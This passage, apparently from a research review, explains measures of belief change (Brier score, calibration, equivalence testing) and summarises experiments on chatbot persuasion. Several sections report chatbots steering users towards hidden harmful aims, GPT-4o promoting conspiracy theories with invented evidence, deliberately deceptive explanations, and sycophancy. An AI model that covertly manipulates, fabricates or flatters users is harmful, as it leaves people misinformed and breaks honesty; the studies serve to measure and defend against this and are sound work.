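The Brier score also rewards people for reporting what they believe. Lower scores are better, and someone whose credence is 0.7 can expect a score of 0.21 if she reports 0.7 and 0.30 if she exaggerates to 1. Kovach and colleagues used a rule of this kind to pay participants. They picked one answer at random, and the smaller its squared error, the better the participant's chance of a $6 bonus. This gives participants a reason to report what they think instead of what they imagine the researchers want, which helps reduce demand effects.

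### What other measures pick up

Researchers use several other measures of belief change, and they disagree about the two chatbots:

| Measure | Before | After Chatbot A | After Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average credence in the claims | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Share of answers that flip to the other side of 0.5 | – | 0% | 50% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's position | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
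| Discernment | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Average gap between credence and the share of claims that are true | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Brier score | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Chatbot B does better on flips here, but only because of where people started. If everyone had begun at 0.4, Chatbot A would have flipped every answer, half of them from right to wrong. Movement towards the chatbot's position is the same for both, since people followed both equally. Discernment clearly distinguishes the two, but it doesn't measure how confident people are overall, so credences of 0.9 and 0.3 give the same discernment as 0.7 and 0.1.

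The fifth row measures calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often the claims prove right. Calibration gets worse after Chatbot B. Before, people gave a confidence of 0.6 to claims that were true half the time, which is fairly close. Afterward, they give 0.3 to claims that are all false, so they are too cautious about rejecting them. Calibration alone is a poor measure of knowledge, because someone who answered 0.5 to every claim in this set would be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular claim.

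The Brier score combines both qualities. When half the claims are true, it equals 0.25, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating true claims from false ones. The penalty is the average squared gap between each credence and the share of claims at that credence that are true. After Chatbot B, the penalty is 0.05 and the reward is 0.25, the largest possible, so the score is 0.05. After Chatbot A, the penalty is 0.16 and the reward is 0, so the score is 0.41.

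The choice of measure can also change the conclusion in real data. Wu and colleagues varied the tone (hesitant, neutral or emphatic) and detail of the AI's answers. Short answers had one citation and one key fact, while detailed ones had at least two citations, two key facts and two statistics. Each participant saw 24 answers, with every combination of tone and detail appearing twice in fact-checking and twice in opinion evaluation.

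On the 100-point slider, people moved an average of 10.6 points towards hesitant answers, 15.6 towards neutral ones and 13.2 towards emphatic ones. Both the neutral and the emphatic tone were significantly more persuasive than the hesitant one on this measure, but in the statistical model of flips only the neutral tone had a significant advantage, roughly doubling the odds of a flip. Detailed answers were more persuasive than short ones on both measures. They moved people an estimated 3.7 points further on the slider, although the paper gives the same average movement, 11.6 points, for short and detailed answers, apparently by mistake.

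People also moved more in fact-checking than in opinion evaluation (15.4 points against 10.9). The AI's facts were right whatever its tone, so the study shows which style moves people most, but not which one helps them tell true answers from false ones.

### PUPPET

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, PUPPET, that includes more of the parts described above. Researchers from MIT and Carnegie Mellon recruited 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as "Should I start investing?", and rated a related statement from 0 to 100, in this case that investing more money, even in high-risk investments, is generally beneficial. Participants then exchanged five to ten messages with a chatbot based on GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

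The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions. Two had a hidden harmful aim, such as serving a commercial interest, and two had a hidden aim meant to benefit the user. The other two were active controls, instructed to give balanced pros and cons and not push the user towards a decision. In each pair, one version tailored its messages to the participant's personality and values. To reduce demand effects, the researchers began with distractor questions and later asked participants to describe in their own words what had influenced them.

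Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. This figure includes people who put the slider in a slightly different place the second time, so it would be above zero even if the conversations had no effect. The net change was much smaller. The paper gives a standardised effect of 0.148, or roughly 3 points, though some movement cancelled out because the harmful and beneficial versions had opposing aims. A harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that participants moved towards the harmful belief, which is better evidence of influence.

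PUPPET can show that a chatbot steered people, but not what they learned, because statements such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" have no agreed truth value and so can't be given a Brier score. The second rating also came straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long any change lasted.

A follow-up study shows why tests should also include messages worth believing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that labels manipulative messages during a conversation and explains the tactic and hidden aim behind them. Among 488 participants, those who saw the labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those who did not. This is a large effect and useful protection against a harmful chatbot. But every chatbot in the experiment had a harmful aim, so a person who distrusted everything it wrote would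 have done very well.

Smith and colleagues caution that badly calibrated warnings could make people too sceptical of AI in general. To find out whether the labels improve discernment, researchers would also have to test the interface with honest chatbots and check that people still accept their good advice. The labels may also produce demand effects, because labelling a message manipulative gives participants a strong hint about how to respond.

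### Showing that two results are the same

Suppose researchers run that test and find no significant difference between what people learn from an honest chatbot with the labels and without them. This means only that chance could plausibly explain the difference they found. In a small or noisy study, chance could plausibly explain quite a large difference, so the result doesn't show that the labels do no harm.

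To show that two results are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the smallest difference that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out differences beyond the margin in both directions. At the usual 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, lies entirely inside the margin. Here are three invented results with a margin of 3 points:

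| Difference | 90% interval | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −6 to 8 | No | No, the study can't tell |
| 0.5 points | −1.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 to 2.5 | Yes | Yes, there is a difference but it is too small to matter |

The margin needs a justification, because almost any results would count as equivalent under a wide enough margin. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, 3 points might be too wide.

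On tone, Wu and colleagues conclude from the flips that highly confident answers "were not more persuasive than low-confidence ones". They found no significant advantage for confident answers, but they report no equivalence test, so there could still have been a moderate advantage, and the slider data suggest there was.

PUPPET is a similar case. Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 115 people and a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ratings changed by an average of 15.8 points, which the paper calls "virtually identical" to the original 15.7. If the reported standard deviations are correct, the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −3.3 to +3.5 points. The replication therefore rules out a 5-point difference between the two chatbots, but a 3-point difference remains possible.

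The opposite mistake is to treat every statistically significant difference as important. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, people and language models both deviated significantly from Bayes' rule, yet the paper describes all of them as accurate at the task.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Experiments with hundreds of people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to predict belief change with software. Shen and colleagues first scored the PUPPET conversations using prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with how much people's beliefs changed, and the correlation was weak (0.137). Readers can be unmoved by a message that contains flattery or false urgency and persuaded by one that uses no recognised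 tactic.

The researchers then gave four language models the conversation and the person's first rating, and asked them to predict the second rating. When the models had no personal information about the participant, the correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The predictions were clearly better than chance, but even those of the best model, GPT-4o, accounted for only about a fifth of the variation between people. Adding the participants' demographics and personality scores made no consistent difference.

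These predictions are about as accurate as guessing that every rating will stay the same. That guess would be wrong by 15.7 points on average, since that is how far ratings moved. Without personal information, GPT-4o was wrong by 14.3 points and Llama-3.1-70B by 16.6. The models do a little better on a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, so their predictions contain some information about who will change a lot. DeepSeek-V3.1 had an average error of nearly zero because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but it still missed individual ratings by 15.6 points on average.

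The conversations given to these models also included a real person's replies to the chatbot, perhaps "that makes sense" or "I'm not convinced". A model that fully replaced the person would have to produce those replies itself.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a task closer to this. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated each participant from their demographics, personality and first answer. For five of the six models, the average final answer did not differ significantly from the human average.

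At one point the paper takes such a result to mean that a model "faithfully simulated the human sample on this measure". An equivalence test guards against this mistake, and other results in the same paper weaken the conclusion. GPT-5-Mini came closest to the human average, with a difference of 0.01 on a five-point scale, but its answers differed from individual participants' answers by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error among the six models. For all six, the spread of answers differed significantly from the human spread. The models changed their answers more often than people did, but usually by less, and their rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no relation to the participants' rankings.

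The models also depended heavily on people's real first answers. When Pohl and colleagues withheld those answers and had the models generate a starting view from each person's profile, all six models got the final answers significantly wrong. Even for this limited use, researchers still have to ask people what they believe before giving them anything to read.

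## Do conversations with chatbots leave users better informed?

Perhaps 13% of eligible UK voters asked a chatbot about politics in the run-up to the 2024 general election. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, based this estimate on a survey of 2,499 people. They then ran randomised trials with another 2,858 people to test how asking chatbots about politics affects people's beliefs. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems.

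Some trials suggest that people who look things up with a chatbot end up somewhat better informed. In other large experiments, researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people, and the effect on people's beliefs depended on the position it was told to argue for.

### Looking things up

In the main trial, 1,147 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with true and false claims about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude or Mistral) and the rest used a search engine. Afterwards, everyone rated the claims on all four topics again. The two topics each person had not researched served as the control.

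Doing research made people better at telling true claims from false ones. They agreed more with true claims and less with false ones, and the gap in agreement widened by 0.26 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32) on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, compared with an average gap of 0.67. Research also made their political views slightly more progressive, by about the same amount with either tool.

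Chatbot users gained 0.02 more than search users, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance to treat differences within 0.05 as negligible, and they support their conclusion by noting that the interval contains this margin. But an equivalence test requires the interval to fall inside the margin. The trial detected no difference, but chatbots could still be better than search by about half of the total effect of research, or worse by about a third of it. Chatbot users finished sooner, taking 17.9 minutes on average compared with 19.8 for search users.

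In a further study with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to support whatever the user already believed about the issue and another to argue for a randomly chosen side. Discernment rose about as much with these versions as with standard GPT-4o (a difference of 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). The researchers didn't compare these versions directly with search, so the claim that even a persuasive or sycophantic chatbot matches search combines two separate comparisons.

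The UK AI Security Institute sums up the trials by saying that chatbots "left people better informed, not worse". This is fair if it means better informed than before they did any research. Taylor and Richey found a similar result in *AI chatbots and political learning*, which describes two survey experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people who had no help and about as much as people who used Google.

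*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports an experiment with the opposite result. GPT-4o retrieved less relevant and more controversial content than Google News. Its users reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used it in a chatbot format. Users' reports of how much they learned are therefore poor evidence of what they know. The results may differ because models are usually trained on a great deal of text about subjects like vaccines or immigration, but depend on what they retrieve for recent news. This is a guess, since none of these experiments varied the age of the facts.

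### Slanted summaries of history

A text can slant a subject without stating anything false, by stressing some facts over others. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers still learn the facts from such a text. Their first experiment involved no deliberate slant. In it, 193 people read about 500 words on the Seattle General Strike of 1919, either in a blog post by experts at the University of Washington or in a summary by ChatGPT. Those who read ChatGPT's summary then answered more factual questions correctly than those who read the blog post.

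In a second experiment with about 1,900 people, AI summaries also beat Wikipedia articles, whether or not readers knew that AI had written the summaries. This was true even when the researchers had prompted ChatGPT to slant the events politically.

The first experiment gave ChatGPT an advantage. The researchers had it write five questions based on the experts' post, then gave it the questions and answers in a separate session and told it to write a summary that would let readers answer them. This made it likely that both texts contained the same basic facts and reduced the risk of invented ones. But the experts wrote their post without seeing the questions, and a person who had seen them might have written an equally effective summary. The result shows that people can learn facts well from a short AI text, but it is weaker evidence that they learn better from AI than from experts.

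Karell and colleagues tested recall, which slant may not affect even when it changes opinions. A reader can remember how many workers went on strike and still come away with a one-sided view of whether the strike was justified.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive, with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political positions. Each participant rated their agreement with statements about a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and rated the statements again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges without losing their basic pay, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

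The average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.9 points more. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training computation.

The researchers also varied the strategy in the model's instructions. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that psychologists and campaigners have recommended did worse than the simple instruction. One was moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before making any argument.

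To explain this pattern, Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The correlation between density and persuasion was 0.77, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is quite uncertain. In a separate analysis, density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all experimental conditions, and 75% when the analysis included only models that received their final training from companies such as OpenAI.

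If a chatbot changes people's minds by giving them many relevant facts, it may also leave them better informed. Whether it does depends on whether the facts are true and fairly selected.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations and used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The average rating was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, the researchers' lenient threshold for counting a claim as accurate.

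The most effective instruction, which told models to use facts and evidence, led them to make more claims, but a smaller share of those claims were accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

The researchers also compared different kinds of post-training, which follows a model's initial training on text. In one, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least 12 possible replies would be, and the system sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. In another, the researchers trained the model to imitate conversations that had persuaded people.

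| Change | Persuasive effect (points) | Share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Second model picks the most persuasive reply | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to invent information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The first two rows show a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but the fall in the second is small. The third shows that training can make a model more accurate without making it noticeably less persuasive. Among models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off therefore seems to come from particular ways of increasing persuasion, and developers may be able to avoid it.

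The last row concerns whether false claims persuade people better than true ones. Telling a Llama model to invent information did not make it more persuasive than telling it to use facts, but this direct test was weak because the instruction to invent raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They cautiously conclude that the false claims are a by-product of producing so many claims.

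Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training. The persuasive effect rises to 15.9 points on average, and to 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. These conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% in an average conversation. Users therefore saw about seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate claims instead of five. They could come away with more true beliefs and more false ones. The researchers can't tell whether the balance was good or bad, because they measured agreement with policies and didn't test people on the claims.

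### Can skilled people do the same?

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with people who argue professionally or competitively. In the first of four studies, participants discussed one of ten UK policies by text with either an AI or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

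The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a control conversation about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI also moved people 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public did, and 5.6 points more than the winners of a tournament that had selected the most persuasive of more than a thousand people.

In the second study, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and check what the AI would have written at any point. After coaching, they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which was not significant (interval −0.5 to 2.5). Coaching may have helped a little, but an improvement of more than 2.5 points is unlikely. The AI was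 still 4.1 points more persuasive than the coached debaters.

Without limits, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were fell by about 12 points out of 100, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well their partner understood them. Both results fit the idea that the AI wins by supplying more information. But the limits changed message length, speed and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the number of claims. Shorter,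 slower messages may also give people more time to think of objections.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. The coaching figures imply that the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. They then persuaded people as well as an AI that made about 12, so each of their claims apparently had more effect. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might take the number itself as a sign of a strong case. The third explanation could apply even to someone who had understood very little, since only the first two would have listeners evaluate the arguments much.

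The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners' suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

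The AI could also get people to act. In the fourth study, it persuaded them to give Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group did, while professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence. The larger donations alone don't show whether people learned how the charity uses its money.

### Conspiracy theories, in both directions

Unlike most policy positions, conspiracy theories are usually either true or false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and to rate how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. An AI fact-checker rated 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

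The first three of their four experiments all used GPT-4o, with different safeguards:

| Version of GPT-4o | Arguing against the theory | Arguing for it | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed (1,092 people) | −12.1 points | +13.6 points | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard (814 people) | −12.9 points | +11.9 points | 4.5% | 22.8% |
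| Standard, with an instruction to be truthful (818 people) | −11.0 points | +4.6 points | 4.0% | 5.9% |

Without the instruction to be truthful, the chatbot could raise belief in a theory about as much as it could lower it. Participants' belief began at about 55 on average. For someone with a credence of 0.55 in a false theory, a fall of 12.1 points improves the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.18, and a rise of 13.6 points worsens it to 0.47. So the chatbot left people better or worse informed depending on which side the researchers had told it to take.

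The truth had some advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of the people whose chatbot argued against the theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's position, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot argued for it. It seems that falsehoods often made people somewhat more open to a theory, while better-supported arguments more often led people to abandon it.

OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the standard version of GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of cases. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments reduced the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and barely weakened debunking. The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which almost always refused to promote the theories, so newer models may differ a lot from GPT-4o.

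The instruction to be truthful did not completely remove the harm. People still moved 4.6 points towards theories that were nearly all false, even though the fact-checker rated only 5.9% of the chatbot's relevant claims as false. A one-sided selection of true statements can mislead, and checking each claim separately would not catch this.

These experiments had no control group that discussed an unrelated topic. Costello and colleagues justify this by pointing to earlier studies in which such groups barely changed their beliefs. Regression to the mean can't easily explain the results, because two randomly assigned groups moved in opposite directions from about the same starting point. Demand effects are harder to exclude, since the chatbot openly argued for one side.

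After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after the correction. The false beliefs were reversible, but few people outside an experiment are told that their chatbot lied to them and then shown a point-by-point rebuttal.

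Participants' opinions of the chatbot were not a useful warning sign. When it promoted a theory rather than arguing against it, their trust in AI rose more, and they rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative. This may be because the chatbot was supporting an idea they already found partly plausible.

Other experiments confirm that people revise false beliefs in conversation with AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, belief in a conspiracy theory fell by 10 points, and belief in other poorly supported claims by 5. The drop did not differ significantly by whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert, which suggests that they were not simply deferring to a machine.

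DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held. The conversations partly corrected the misconceptions, but the correction was 28% smaller when participants had first read that the model was biased against their party. That warning was about the model in general, not whether its economics was right, so it weakened a correction that would have improved people's beliefs.

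### How long the changes last

These figures would matter less if the changes in belief faded within a day. In the *Levers* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people a month after they had talked with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the original effect remained for one set of conversations and 42% for another.

The comparison with human persuaders had a longer follow-up, which the researchers had not originally planned. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants from the first three studies for their views again, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They found no remaining effect on donations.

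The effects of a single conversation thus seem to fade considerably but not disappear. The two studies used different models and policies, so their figures don't track the decline of a single effect. Both also tested people after isolated conversations, while many users talk to chatbots every week. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, increase it or become less effective over time, a question Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research.

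Lasting effects are less likely to be demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think researchers want, because participants would have had little reason to repeat those answers months later. But a lasting effect doesn't show that people know more, since they can hold on to false beliefs as well as true ones. They may also keep an opinion after forgetting every fact that led to it.

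### Why the results differ

In the political knowledge trials, people became better at telling true claims from false ones. In the conspiracy experiments, they moved about equally towards true and false conclusions. The conspiracy theories also concerned questions of fact, such as whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft, and GPT-4o raised belief in such theories by about 12 points. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the difference, that the political knowledge trials tested facts while persuasion works mainly on attitudes. Two other findings fit that explanation: people changed their minds about policies in *Levers*, and a political slant left factual recall intact in the history experiments.

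The chatbot's task probably matters more. When a user researches a topic, a chatbot with standard instructions mostly tries to answer the user's questions. A chatbot instructed to persuade starts from the conclusion and selects or invents support for it. This explanation is an inference from separate studies. None of these experiments tested it directly by randomly assigning people either to research a set of claims or to be persuaded about them.

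Users of the GPT-4o version that argued for a randomly chosen side learned about as much as users of the standard version, which seems to contradict this explanation. But Luettgau and colleagues averaged over both sides. If the chatbot pushed half of the participants towards the truth and half away from it, the effects could largely cancel out. Separate results for each side would show whether this happened. The chatbot also argued about an issue as a whole, such as immigration, while the test covered particular facts. It could persuade someone to support a stricter immigration policy without misleading them about the number of immigrants.

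The accuracy of the chatbot's claims may explain most of these results. People's views moved towards those claims, and they often couldn't tell which were false, so they learned more when more of the claims were true. The instruction to be truthful supports this, because it made GPT-4o much worse at promoting false theories but only slightly worse at correcting them. Users can't normally see whether a chatbot has been instructed to persuade them, so someone who asks about aircraft trails may get a one-sided case that looks like an ordinary answer.

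## Can users tell which statements to believe?

A user who can't check an answer has to judge it by what is on the screen, such as how confident it sounds, how long and detailed it is, and whether it cites sources or gives reasons. Each of these cues helps only if it is more common in true answers than in false ones.

### The calibration gap

A language model's probabilities are often a better guide than its wording to whether an answer is right. On a multiple-choice question, the model assigns a probability to each option, and it tends to be right more often when its chosen option has a high probability. Users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much users miss. They gave exam questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 and trivia questions to GPT-4o, and recorded the probability that each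 model assigned to its own answer. Participants then read the question, the answer and the model's explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right.

The researchers first measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing that confidence with the share that were right. Participants' estimates were much worse calibrated than the models' own probabilities, and this difference is the calibration gap. On the exam questions, the gap arose mainly because participants overestimated the models. The choice of questions may have contributed to this overestimation. The researchers picked questions from the whole range of model confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of them and PaLM2 on 50%, and someone used to a more accurate chatbot would have expected too much.

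A second measure is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, in which people gave the right answer higher confidence. Guessing would score 0.50 and perfect judgement 1.00. The measure doesn't depend on how high people's estimates are overall.

| Answers | Model's own probabilities | People who read the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, exam questions | 0.75 | 0.60 |
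| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and was either long, short or limited to the answer and the statement of confidence. Participants' confidence in the answers closely followed the stated confidence. Longer explanations also made participants more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (0.54 for long explanations against 0.57 for the answer and statement of confidence alone).

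The researchers then simulated a chatbot whose wording matched its probabilities, by keeping only the estimates for which the two happened to agree. The calibration gap shrank for all three models, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful improves a decision only if the user has a better alternative, and these participants generally did not. They had followed the model in 82% of cases, and when they departed from it they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

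### Reasons and fact checks that mislead

An explanation can also make a false answer more convincing. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 589 Americans rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw only "This is true" or "This is false", while others also saw a reason written by GPT-3, an early language model.

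Wrong verdicts without explanations raised belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. The researchers had selected the best explanations from several attempts, so the experiment shows how much GPT-3 could mislead people with human help, but not how often it did so by itself.

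Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty or emotional content may explain this, as it may for fake news. A simpler possibility is that many people already leaned towards the correct answer, so their ratings had less room to move towards the truth than away from it.

Readers believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. But people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline that came with a deceptive explanation.

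An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also included trivia, and one of its printed examples appears to have its labels reversed. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and pairs it with an "honest" explanation about matte black paint. Flight recorders are bright orange, which is the reason given in the supposedly deceptive explanation.

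Advice can do harm without any intent to deceive. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 Americans. Some also saw fact checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which rated 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as uncertain. It rated only three of the 20 true headlines as true, four as false, and 13 as uncertain.

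ChatGPT's fact checks did not improve discernment. Among people who had to read them, discernment fell by 4.5 percentage points (interval −10.0 to 0.9), so the effect could be anything from a substantial loss to almost nothing. Fact checks by people raised discernment by 18.1 points, mostly because readers believed more of the true headlines. ChatGPT rarely confirmed true headlines, so the difference probably reflects the accuracy of the advice more than who wrote it.

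The harm was clearer in particular cases. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it was unsure about them. ChatGPT's uncertainty was in fact evidence in a headline's favour, since 13 of the 15 headlines it was unsure about were true. But participants had no way of knowing this, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise in belief in those 13 headlines. Perhaps participants took a phrase such as "It is possible that" as mild support.

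### Newer models and search summaries

Current models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3 or ChatGPT 3.5, so trusting them is safer on average, but users may not notice the remaining mistakes. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 917 people answered three rounds of questions about short YouTube videos. Some had only the videos, and others also had an assistant based on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers told the assistant to give some people in this second group plausible but wrong answers in the last round.

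People who had not watched the relevant part of a video were 27 to 35 percentage points more accurate with the honest assistant than without AI. With the deceptive assistant, their accuracy fell to around 20%, about 30 points lower than without AI. Average confidence was near 4.5 out of 5 in every condition.

These users had some reason to trust the assistant, since it had been right for two rounds and nothing indicated that it had changed. An assistant that suddenly gets almost everything wrong also differs from ordinary software, which makes occasional errors. But the result shows that people's confidence did not help them notice the errors.

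Search engines now show AI answers to people who never opened a chatbot. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran 11,372 queries in seven countries and found that 51% of health queries returned an AI-generated answer. An answer that links to web pages can still be wrong. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites audits of health and baby care searches that found inconsistencies between Google's AI answers and the pages they cited. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts. Such products change quickly, so the figure is a poor guide to their current accuracy.

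Li and Aral also showed answers from Google's AI Overviews to 4,927 Americans. People trusted the same text less when they believed AI had produced it. Adding references raised their trust, and it rose just as much when the references were broken or invented. Opening the links would have exposed many of the fakes, so readers apparently took links as a sign of quality without opening them.

Distrusting AI in general may not protect people either. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants ranked AI summaries below user reviews as a source. But the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as their rankings indicated. If people don't notice that a summary has influenced them, telling them to trust AI less may have little effect.

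### A source that agrees with the user

The cues described so far are features of the answer itself, but a chatbot can also adapt its answer to the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already think or want to hear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measure it by whether a chatbot accepts false claims, takes the user's side in personal conflicts, supports the user's politics or fails to question how the user has framed a problem.

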